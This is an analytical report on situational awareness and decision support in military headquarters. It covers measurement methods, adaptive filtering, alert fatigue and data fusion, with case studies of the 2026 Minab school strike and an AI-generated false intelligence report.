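The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. A researcher, sometimes posing as a colleague, asks the officer one question at a time and records the speed and accuracy of each answer. Officers score better if they know where to look, which is reasonable for work done in front of screens. But a question may prompt them to look up something they would never have checked otherwise. Officers can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM tends to miss the moments when awareness is most at risk.

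The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-rating usually completed after the task. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists its ten items in three groups. Three items cover demand on attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was), four cover the supply of attention (such as concentration and spare capacity), and three cover understanding (the amount and quality of information the person had, and how familiar the situation felt). The score is understanding − (demand − supply). If an officer's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 16 for demand and 18 for supply, the score is 15 − (16 − 18), or 17.

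SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but people cannot report gaps in their awareness that they haven't noticed. An officer who wrongly believes that a drone has checked the short road will give the same ratings as one who correctly believes it. The formula also mixes awareness with load, since a harder task lowers the score even if the officer knows just as much.

### How well the tests work

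*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which combines 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, found SAGAT to be the best validated of 38 tools. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5 percent of the 152 studies where theory predicted that awareness would differ between conditions, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that followed the method properly. The rate for SPAM was 64 percent. SAGAT's freezes also seem to do little harm. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT worsened performance or raised workload, while six of 15 found that SPAM did one or the other.

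These figures are less conclusive than they look. The validity evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT, although the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Critics have also warned that one of these reviews filtered results by statistical significance, which drops weak correlations and makes the link between awareness and performance seem stronger than it is. The detection rate does not account for false positives, so a test that reported a difference every time, even when there was none, would score 100 percent.

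The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a worse measure of situational awareness than the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) or the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART appears to measure people's confidence in their awareness, which is useful to know but is different from the awareness itself.

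### Scoring shared awareness

To score shared awareness, researchers compare two people's answers to questions that both need to be able to answer. Suppose an intelligence officer and a logistics officer each answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Their totals match, but they may have as few as four correct answers in common.

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 5 |
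| Only the intelligence officer right | 2 |
| Only the logistics officer right | 2 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0 |

The two officers gave the same answer to six of the ten questions, but one of those answers was wrong, so their agreement is 60 percent and their shared correct awareness is 50 percent. If the question they both got wrong was whether anyone has scanned the short road, it may be the most dangerous of the ten, because neither officer will correct the other.

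A joint score of 50 percent is also weak evidence of shared knowledge, because two officers who had never spoken, each with a 70 percent chance of knowing any given answer, would both be right about 49 percent of the time. Anyone testing whether a common operational picture helps people share knowledge should check that the joint score is higher than the individual scores alone would produce.

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, studied 17 people in a military rescue exercise. At each of 15 stops, they asked how many incidents people were aware of, then asked six questions about each one. They penalised anyone who got the number wrong. A person who reported four incidents when there were three was off by a third, so the researchers multiplied that person's average on the other questions by 0.67. These corrections lowered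 the average individual score from 0.27 to 0.21, and the average shared score across all 136 pairs from 0.60 to 0.40.

The shared score is strange because two people cannot have more knowledge in common than either has alone. This happens because the formula, 1 − |p₁ − p₂| ÷ (p₁ + p₂), measures whether two people are about equally accurate. Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions that the two people got right on a question. If each correctly described half of the incidents, the score is a perfect 1, even if they described different halves. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not recover the exact errors, because exercise staff marked the answers as they went along. Researchers who keep every individual answer can count the questions that both people got right.

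### When the measures disagree

A less busy officer should have more attention for the situation, and there is some evidence that awareness is better on average when workload is lower. The link varies between people and between measures, however, so lower workload is not reliable evidence of better awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. But 30 percent of the participants showed no link on either of the two workload measures, a self-rating and a secondary task, and another 50 percent showed a link on only one. Saner and colleagues found that workload ratings did not predict awareness, though with 17 people they could easily have missed a modest effect.

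Staff who share a lot of information do not always have good situational awareness either. In the second week of the exercise that Buchler and colleagues analysed, staff who emailed more people tended to have lower awareness. Writing the emails may have distracted them from the battle, or poorly informed staff may have emailed more colleagues for help. The researchers could not tell which because they had no record of what the emails said.

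*Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study in which higher self-ratings on SART went with greater confidence in one's answers but lower accuracy. The officers aboard the Vincennes, who thought that an airliner was diving at them, might have rated their own awareness highly.

Performance is also an imperfect measure of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between the two. Well-informed people can still choose badly, and poorly informed people can succeed by luck. Success can also bias people's memories, leading those who did well to overrate their awareness. Physiological measures may not reflect an improvement. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) found that a gaze-guided display raised mission scores but did not change pupil size.

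In *Measuring situation awareness in command and control*, Salmon, Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 people worked on the first question of the Combat Estimate, a British military planning process. The researchers measured awareness with freeze questions, self-ratings and interviews about critical incidents. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues report in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that only the freeze questions correlated significantly with performance in this experiment, and that no two methods correlated significantly with each other. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the experiment may have missed weaker ones. Still, the result suggests that incident interviews may be a poor way to check whether a finished system meets officers' needs, even when designers have used them to identify those needs.

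### What a convincing trial would measure

Because none of these measures can replace the others, a trial of a decision-support system should cover load, awareness, decision quality, and recovery when the system is wrong. For the convoy, staff officers could work through a series of scenarios, some with their current tools and some with the new system, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour either. The system would work properly in most scenarios, but in the last one the drone feed would freeze without warning and the map would keep showing yesterday's scan as if it were new. Half the officers would face this fault with their current tools and half with the new system.

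The officers would fill in NASA-TLX after every scenario, and radio checks during it would measure their spare capacity. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a trial of ways to familiarise people with an AI partner, combined mission scores, SAGAT, NASA-TLX and a short quiz on what the AI would do in given situations. That is a better set of measures than most studies use. But the participants filled in NASA-TLX only once, after the final round, so the score could not show which rounds had been hard.

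To measure situational awareness, the researchers would use SAGAT and ask officers how sure they were of each answer, so that they can identify confident mistakes. However, the questions could spoil the test of recovery, because an officer who has just been asked about the age of a scan is likely to check it. In the scenario with the frozen feed, the researchers should therefore wait until the officer has chosen a road before asking their questions.

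Independent experts who don't know which tools an officer had should judge the officer's decisions, using only the information available at the time. An officer shouldn't get credit for luck, such as when a convoy takes an unscanned road and meets no bomb. A points system is more convenient but fixes in advance how much each outcome matters. The *Model Cards* trial, for instance, deducted 400 points for losing the human player and 300 for losing the AI agent.

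To measure recovery, the researchers would record how long officers took to notice the frozen feed and whether they corrected the plan before the trucks reached the turn-off. They would also count how often officers rejected good advice in the other scenarios, since an officer who distrusts everything will catch every fault. The average scores would hide a serious weakness if the new system lowered load and raised awareness in the normal scenarios but officers took longer to notice the frozen feed.

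A trial of whether officers notice a planted fault would need a lot of them, because a fault surprises each officer only once. If 12 out of 20 caught it with the old tools and 15 out of 20 with the new system, chance could easily explain the gap. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take about 150 officers in each group. Few armed forces will spare that many for an experiment, so researchers may have to plant several different faults in existing long exercises.

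## Filtering information and directing attention

In the twenty minutes before the ammunition convoy reaches its turn-off, the brigade headquarters might receive 300 reports, perhaps five of which affect the choice of road. Nobody on duty can read them all, so software sorts them. Each report describes an event, such as a drone losing its signal or a patrol crossing a bridge. The software ranks events, for example by how recent they are and how close to the convoy. The display then hides each event, shows it plainly, highlights it or interrupts the officer with a message or a sound. The officer still has to notice the event, understand it and act on it.

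This process can fail at any step, and fixing one step does little for the others. If the software ranks yesterday's note about fresh digging below a routine fuel report, a brighter highlight will only draw the officer to the fuel report faster. If the officer reads the note but doesn't act on it, a better ranking won't help.

### Fixed, manual and adaptive filters

With a fixed filter, designers decide in advance what a user sees. For example, a logistics officer's map might always leave out friendly aircraft. The officer can learn what is missing, but the designers cannot foresee every situation when aircraft will matter to a convoy.

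Many military maps let users switch layers on and off. Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad argue in *GiCoMAF* that layers are too coarse for drone operators, because several forces share the same map and fill it with items that are irrelevant to any given mission. An operator who switches on the enemy forces layer to see one missile battery also sees all the other enemy units. Switching the layer off reduces clutter, but the operator may then not know when a hidden item becomes important.

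An adaptive interface changes what it shows according to the situation or the user's state. Zak and colleagues' filter adapts to the situation. According to Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025), in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, the filter combines an item's importance to the mission with the probability that the item lies in the operator's area of interest. It recalculates at a set interval, and updating about every 20 seconds seems to work better than updating less often.

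In an experiment that the thesis summarises, this filter somewhat reduced drone operators' cognitive load. It helped more in the second stage of the mission, when they were tired. When operators were alert, heavy filtering could even increase their load, because they searched for the missing information. A moderately cluttered map worked best, so designers should not assume that the emptiest screen is the easiest to use.

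### Cues that follow the commander's gaze

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei and colleagues tested a display that adapts to the user. Their 25 participants were mostly officer cadets, with an average age of 22. Each commanded a simulated mission to get a political convoy through hostile territory, using three large wall screens, a touchscreen table and three simulated drone operators.

An eye tracker in front of the main map followed the participant's gaze. If something important happened, such as a missile destroying a drone, and the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds, the display showed a warning message, changed a colour or blinked a red box. Participants who had already looked there got no cue, which avoided filling the screen with warnings about things they knew.

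Each participant did one trial with the cues and one without, in varying order. Half of the mission score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35 percent on speed, and 15 percent on reporting air strikes that came too late. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = .013), but the gain appeared only among participants who did the unaided trial first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials (p = .770).

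Practice could explain this. Suppose the cues add ten points to a person's score and having done the task once before adds another ten. People who start without the cues then gain 20 points in their second trial. People who start with the cues lose ten points when the cues disappear and gain ten from practice, so their score stays the same. If so, the cues helped everybody. But the cues may instead help only people who already know the task, and the results are consistent with both explanations. Jei and colleagues recommend a further trial in which each person uses only one version of the display.

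Of the participants, 88 percent said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have responded to them unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that participants read the messages but did not recognise them as a special feature, because nobody had told them which trial included the cues. In interviews, some described reading that a drone had been lost and moving another to cover the gap.

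Someone facing away from a visual cue will not see it. A follow-up study, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared the visual cues alone with the same cues plus a beep and a spoken message. The 35 participants came from a university's cadet corps and its veterans' association. None of them did an unaided trial, so the results show only the effect of adding sound.

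With sound, participants noticed 64.3 percent of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8 percent without it. The researchers think the sounds may have kept participants more alert, though they did not measure alertness. Mission scores were about nine points higher out of 100 with sound, but this difference only just reached significance (p = .049). The researchers also built the statistical model behind this result by adding and removing predictors, which tends to make p-values too small.

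Noticing more events did not lead to faster decisions. The system also gave a cue when a participant looked at an event but failed to act, and it gave cues about equally often with and without sound. Jei and colleagues propose that future versions also recommend an action. Spoken cues may work less well in a real headquarters, where there is noise from radios and other people talking.

### Returning after an interruption

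People constantly interrupt commanders. In the first gaze experiment, the researchers twice led each participant away from the screens to solve planning and map problems, then brought them back when the convoy reached a point that required a decision. The visual cues did not significantly change how long participants took to make their first decision. The median time fell from 11 seconds to 7 for complex decisions and rose from 4 to 5 for simple ones, but individual times varied so much that chance could explain both changes.

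A commander who has been away for five minutes needs to know what changed in that time and which changes still need a response. Cues about single events are probably the wrong tool for this. According to Jei and colleagues, earlier studies on the same simulator gave returning commanders an interactive timeline with important events marked.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which people and four drones searched for a safe convoy route, the display sorted events into "urgent" and "solved" tabs and marked each event as "reviewed" once the participant had opened it. A similar list could show a returning duty officer that the drone over the short road has turned back and that nobody has found a replacement. The "reviewed" mark should not remove an event from the urgent list, though, because it shows only that somebody opened the event.

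### The Chalmers adaptive filter

Hallenberg and Palmgren designed a filter with Saab for operators who watch radar contacts on a map. They first tried four ways of marking ten important contacts among 100: enlarging them and fading the rest, putting a rotating ring around them, tinting the surrounding map, and blurring everything else.

Eight participants found at least 95 percent of the important contacts with every version, so the designers chose between them mainly by participants' opinions. Many participants thought the rotating rings would become tiring. The tint looked different over land and sea, and people thought the two shades meant different things. Some worried that blurring removed too much detail. The designers therefore chose enlarging and fading, and strengthened the difference between the two groups of contacts.

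Five people with military experience of such systems and one human-factors engineer then tested this filter. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five of 150 contacts, and the participant had to click on all five. With the filter on, three of the five stood out, while the other two faded into the background with everything else. The designers did this deliberately because a real filter will sometimes suppress something relevant.

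In some rounds, participants also listened to a series of letters and had to respond when a letter matched the previous one. In the hardest rounds, they had to compare each letter with the one two places earlier.

| Extra task | Better with filter | Better without | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match the letter two places back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

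Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps under high workload, but their sample is too small to establish that. Only five participants performed differently with and without the filter. Even if the filter made no difference, at least four of those five would do better with it about 19 percent of the time. The test did not measure workload directly, and it measured situational awareness by how many contacts people found, which covers perception but not comprehension or projection. The test also did not use a real AI, as the designers chose which contacts to highlight and told participants to assume that the choices were right.

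Participants clicked on nearly all the highlighted contacts, but they had more trouble finding the two faded ones than finding ringed contacts on an unfiltered map. A filter can therefore raise the total score while concentrating the misses on contacts the software ranked too low. A higher total would not make up for missing a faded aircraft that was about to attack.

Participants' views of the filter also changed as the work got harder. With no extra task, all six felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it, but in the hardest rounds the ratings favoured the filter. This and the earlier finding about tired drone operators are reasons to make strong filtering available for busy periods instead of leaving it on all day.

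### Highlighting fewer and better things

An earlier experiment by Frame, Maresca and colleagues (2024, first published online in 2022), *Evaluation of Simulated Recognition Aids for Human Sensemaking in Applied Surveillance Scenarios*, shows how much depends on what the software selects. Novices and intelligence analysts watched overhead videos of simulated compounds. One version placed a small globe above every person and vehicle, imitating Project Maven as it was then. Another placed globes only above items relevant to the intelligence question, which could include less obvious objects such as weapons and gas canisters.

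The selective globes helped people identify the important items, but marking every person and vehicle did not. Neither version helped people work out what the events meant. Frame and colleagues simulated both aids, and someone who already knew the answer chose what the selective one would mark. A real system would first have to infer what the analyst is looking for, and an analyst who follows its highlights could miss whatever it fails to mark.

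### False alarms and ignored alerts

A system that classifies 95 percent of reports correctly can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 300 reports arrive in twenty minutes, and five of them matter to a convoy. If the system flags all five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the duty officer gets about 20 alerts, and about 15 of them are false. After a few such shifts, the officer may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

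Medicine has long had a problem with clinicians dismissing alerts. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on wearable health monitors, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts such as warnings about drug interactions. An override may be correct, since many warnings do not apply to the particular patient, but routinely overriding warnings makes it easier to dismiss one that does apply.

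In the convoy example, raising the threshold for an alert might cut the false alarms from 15 to three but miss one of the five important reports. That would be a good trade if the missed report concerned a late fuel truck, but a terrible one if it concerned a bomb. Designers should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of event, based on how much harm missing it would do.

*Project Hermes* also limits how often its system can interrupt the user. A fixed cap like this suits a health app but could be dangerous in a headquarters, because an attack generates many genuine alerts at once. Grouping related alerts is safer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cybersecurity research, treats grouping as a separate stage of screening, after filtering and triage. If a radio relay fails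 and twelve trucks stop reporting their positions, one alert that names the relay and lists the trucks is more useful than twelve separate ones.

The timing of alerts also matters. *ErgoAssist* (2026) tested a wearable device that took the user's mental load into account before giving posture alerts. In this preliminary experiment with 13 people, the device gave fewer alerts, and people did better at arithmetic, than when the alerts depended on posture alone. Unlike a posture alert, a military alert may be too urgent to delay, so any system that holds alerts back should give each one a deadline. A report about the short road has to reach the officer well before the trucks get to the turn-off, however busy the officer is.

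Testers in a headquarters should record whether the officer acted on each important event in time, including events that produced no alert. A low number of alerts does not prove that a design works, since a system that never issued any would have the lowest count. *ErgoAssist* makes the same point about posture, where success means that people sit up.

### Hidden items that later matter

The patrol's note about digging beside the culvert might have been irrelevant when it arrived, because no one planned to use the short road that day. A filter could reasonably have hidden it. Once a convoy is heading that way, the note becomes one of the most important items in the headquarters. The filter should therefore rank reports when they arrive and re-rank them whenever the plan changes.

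Re-ranking will sometimes fail, so people need a way to find what the filter has suppressed. Hallenberg and Palmgren advise fading less important items instead of removing them, so that operators can look further when they have time. But when the designers faded low-priority contacts in a list, operators thought those contacts might no longer be active. A faded item needs a label or a distinct style that separates "low priority" from "out of date".

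If fading items doesn't clear a crowded map enough, the display can hide some and show how many it has hidden and why, for example "14 reports hidden on this road, 2 about explosives". One click should bring them all back. Some categories, such as suspected bombs on a route in use, should never be hidden automatically. The list of exceptions has to stay short, though, because every staff section will want its own reports on it.

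### Displays that change unexpectedly

Adaptive displays can confuse people even when each change is sensible. Hallenberg and Palmgren showed operators a screen divided into several windows, in which the software could zoom in on an area or switch to a more important contact. Operators understood a change in one window, but changes in two windows at once confused them, and with three they lost track of all three.

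A list that reordered itself caused similar trouble. Operators could see that entries had moved but couldn't tell what had happened, and asked for arrows and numbers showing how far each one had risen or fallen. They also wanted the contact they were examining to stay selected when the list changed. Both requests are easy to meet. The software can also make changes one at a time and keep a short history of them for anyone who was looking elsewhere.

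Hallenberg and Palmgren cite a 2008 study in which the accuracy of an adaptive interface affected performance more than its predictability did, although users liked both. The operators in the Chalmers study nevertheless wanted to be able to override the AI or turn it off. An officer comparing two roads should at least be able to freeze the display, with urgent alerts still appearing at the edge.

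### Misjudging the user

Interfaces that adapt to the user have to estimate what the user has seen or how busy they are, and the estimate may be wrong. Both gaze experiments had only one eye tracker, aimed at the main map, so a participant who learned of a destroyed drone from another screen could still have received a cue about it. A more serious error is to withhold a cue the user needs, which happens when someone looks straight at a symbol while thinking about something else.

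Estimates of cognitive load are no more dependable. In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, people playing a strategy game reported a higher load when they had to multitask, but the variation in the time between their heartbeats did not change significantly across the group. A filter controlled by that signal could have stayed off when players needed it. *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* describes more promising work with brain signals, including NASA studies that used them to guide automation in simulated missions. The results still varied with the task and the pilots' strategies.

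In the first trial of the follow-up gaze experiment, participants did best when their scanning was moderately regular. By the second trial, the regularity of their scanning no longer predicted their scores. A system that learned what good scanning looks like from beginners could therefore misjudge the same people an hour later, and could misjudge experienced commanders even more.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes inferring an operator's load from the platform they already work on, without extra sensors. A headquarters system could, for instance, count an officer's open tasks and unanswered messages. This would be easier to introduce than electrodes, but an empty queue may mean that the officer is either idle or dealing with a crisis by telephone.

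*Always in (partner) action*, a study of teamwork in simulated flight, points out that most adaptive systems also consider only one operator's state. In a staff section, such a system might hold back an alert because the intelligence officer is busy, even though the logistics officer at the next desk is free and could deal with it. Sending the alert to the logistics officer after a short delay would solve this, if both officers can see who has taken it on.

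Designers can limit the harm from errors in these estimates by using them mainly to add cues. If the system wrongly registers an event as missed, the officer sees one unnecessary cue, but if it suppresses the only warning because it wrongly registers the event as seen, the trucks may take the wrong road. The sensors will also fail at times. In the first gaze experiment, the researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker properly for two of the 25 participants. When this happens, the display should indicate that the adaptive cues are off and go back to showing every important alert.

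## Giving a headquarters a shared picture

A filter determines what one officer sees, but several officers have to choose the convoy's road together, and they will struggle if each works from different facts. Armed forces try to prevent this with a common operational picture. Software builds much of that picture through data fusion, which combines reports from different sources into one estimate of what is where. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as both a data-fusion and a decision-support program.

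### How reports become one map

Suppose a drone detects a truck near the culvert on the short road, and a patrol watching from a ridge also reports a truck there. The software must determine whether they saw the same truck. It converts both reports to the same coordinates and compares the distance between them with the likely position errors. If the drone's positions are typically off by 30 metres along the road and the patrol's by 40, two reports of the same truck will typically differ by about √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. Reports 60 metres apart could easily describe one parked truck, but reports 250 metres apart probably describe two. A moving truck can travel more than a kilometre in the two minutes between reports, so the software also compares features such as vehicle type and heading.

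Errors in matching reports mislead the staff. If the software merges reports of two different trucks, one disappears from the map. If it fails to merge two reports of the same truck, the enemy appears to be gathering vehicles.

When the software merges two reports, it gives more weight to the more accurate one, usually by weighting each in inverse proportion to the square of its error. Here the drone's position would count for 64 percent and the patrol's for 36 percent. The merged position would have a typical error of 24 metres, smaller than that of either report alone.

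That improvement is real only if the reports are independent. If the patrol never saw the truck and only repeated what the drone crew said on the radio, the merged position would look more precise although nobody had learned anything new. Counting a report twice does more damage with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the staff put the chance of a bomb by the culvert at 20 percent, and a report of fresh digging is four times as likely if there is a bomb as if there isn't. One report raises the chance to 50 percent. If the same report comes back through another headquarters and the software treats it as new, the chance rises to 80 percent.

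Reports also contradict each other. Yesterday at 16:20 a drone scanned the short road and found nothing, and at 17:10 a patrol noticed the digging. A system could keep the newest report, which is the patrol's, but if nobody entered the drone scan until midnight and the system goes by time of entry, it will show the road as clear. It could instead trust the source that is usually more reliable, but a drone that is better at finding vehicles may still miss a patch of disturbed earth. It could also keep both reports and mark the road as disputed, which takes some of an officer's attention but leaves the question open for someone who can send a drone to look.

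The software creates a view for each role. The logistics officer's map might show roads, travel times and ammunition, while the intelligence officer's shows detections and the areas that nobody has scanned. If both views use the same record, a single correction updates both. This avoids relying on people to correct each section's own copy, which they can forget to do.

### Why one screen can produce two understandings

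A logistics officer may assume that a short road is safe because it looks empty on the map, while the intelligence officer knows that nobody has scanned it. Studying the map more closely will not show either of them that they understand it differently. A shared display can even make them less likely to talk, because each assumes that the other has seen what is on it.

Putting everything on everyone's screen would not solve this, and it would bring back the clutter that filters remove. So designers have to decide how much of the picture people need to share. Endsley argues that team members need the same awareness only where their jobs overlap. In 2006, the human-factors researchers Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a different theory, distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In their view, people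 in different jobs understand even the same fact differently because they use it for different purposes, so their awareness needs to be compatible rather than identical.

For example, the unscanned road means a possible delay of an hour and a half to the logistics officer and a gap in drone coverage to the intelligence officer. Neither would work better by thinking like the other, but the intelligence officer has to tell the logistics officer as soon as a drone scans the road.

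Endsley has objected that awareness exists only in people's minds, since a database does not understand anything. The dispute mainly affects what designers test. A designer who follows Endsley will ask both officers about the road and compare their answers, while one who follows Stanton and Salmon will trace whether news of a fresh scan got to the logistics officer before the trucks reached the turn-off. A good trial would do both, because officers who know the same things can still fail to pass on a later change, and a message can arrive on time and be misunderstood.

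The distributed account is dangerous if people take it to mean that a fact is available once it is stored somewhere. A fact can be on a headquarters server without anyone involved in the decision knowing it. According to several reports, this is how a US missile came to hit a school in Iran.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood within the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had once belonged to the base but had been a separate school for more than a decade. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers phoned parents to collect their children early. Some children were still waiting when explosions struck at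 least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Satellite images had shown for years that the site had changed. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, lists a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital tool. But that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the database still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says staff reviewed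 the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed the targets did not know. The list of sites that forces must not strike was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office. He said that staff there knew this, and that cuts to the office stopped its work on updating the list.

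Early and later coverage disagreed about what part AI played. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts and planners behind target lists built over many years. A new wall or entrance is hard to notice without an older image for comparison. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. He also argued that even an internet search could have prevented the strike.

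Bloomberg reported in September on an internal Pentagon review that remains unpublished. As EconoTimes and Chennamkulath recount the report, people involved in the review described old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Maven had cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

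Both accounts trace the error to an old record that people failed to correct, but they differ on whether AI made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know, because Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, before investigators had submitted their findings. Albergotti may be right that AI could have found the school, but a program that ranks sites from a database will not search the internet for schools unless someone has built in that check.

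Maven may have contributed through the same double counting that affects reports of digging. According to Bloomberg's sources, military records still labelled the site a Guard facility when Maven recommended it. If the recommendation relied on that label, it added no new evidence that the building was military, and an officer who took it as confirmation would have counted one outdated record twice. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the related argument that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into operational decisions faster and with fewer chances to verify it.

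CNN also reported a failure that linking databases would not have fixed. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is correct, the commanders did not know that the building was a school, but they had reason to know that nobody had checked it recently.

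This relies largely on anonymous sources. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor announced a release date, and President Trump has said he does not think the US carried out the strike.

Even the number of dead depends on the source. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. In March Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, while Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media announced a total of 168 deaths, but Cohen attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults. Either state media published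 both counts, or someone copied the 168 and attached it to the wrong group. Military reports can go wrong in the same way when people pass on a figure without its definition.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A correct observation failed to spread at Minab, but a false one spread quickly in the spring of 2026, during the same war. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that an intelligence report of a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the US military.

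In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) recounts what four sources told CNN about an episode that one of them said "almost started a war." An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went to others in the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

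*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond when asked about the incident.

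The format probably caused much of the harm. Officers learn to trust a standard intelligence report because they expect an analyst to have weighed the sources before writing it. Language models can reproduce the layout and tone without that work, so a familiar format is no longer good evidence that anyone has checked the contents. If the report had arrived as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, its readers might have asked sooner where the claim came from.

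Better links between databases would have helped at Minab, but they could have made this case worse by spreading the false report to more screens. Officials stopped the operation because they could still trace the conclusion back to the underlying intelligence, and because someone decided to look. A shared picture should make that check quick enough to do before the aircraft take off.

### Source and age on every item

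For the short road, an officer who selects the line on the map could see a record like this one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | No vehicles or obstacles seen |
| Source | One drone video, scanned by software; no analyst has watched it |
| Observed | Yesterday, 16:20 |
| Entered | Yesterday, 23:50 |
| Last review | Today, 06:00; text only, no new images |
| Disputed by | Patrol note of fresh digging near the culvert, observed yesterday, 17:10 |
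| Used in | Route plan for the ammunition convoy |

The record needs separate times for steps such as observation and review because people easily confuse them. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and a display that showed only the last review date would have made the entry look current. An officer choosing a road most needs the time of observation, so the map itself should show it, and the other fields can appear after a click.

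Each item of information has to stay linked to its source through every later step. If an analyst uses a chatbot to combine a manifest with intercepted messages and write a report, the report should list the manifest and the messages as sources. It should also mark which sentences the model wrote and whether a person has checked them against those sources. Software that merges reports can use the same lists to detect when two reports rely on the same drone video, and count that video once.

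Information also ages at different speeds. A truck's recorded position may be useless after five minutes, while a bridge's usually stays correct. Buildings change use slowly enough that people stop checking them, but the errors accumulate. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list of 1,000 changed use each year and nobody rechecked them, about 130 entries would be out of date after seven years, and they would look no different from the other 870.

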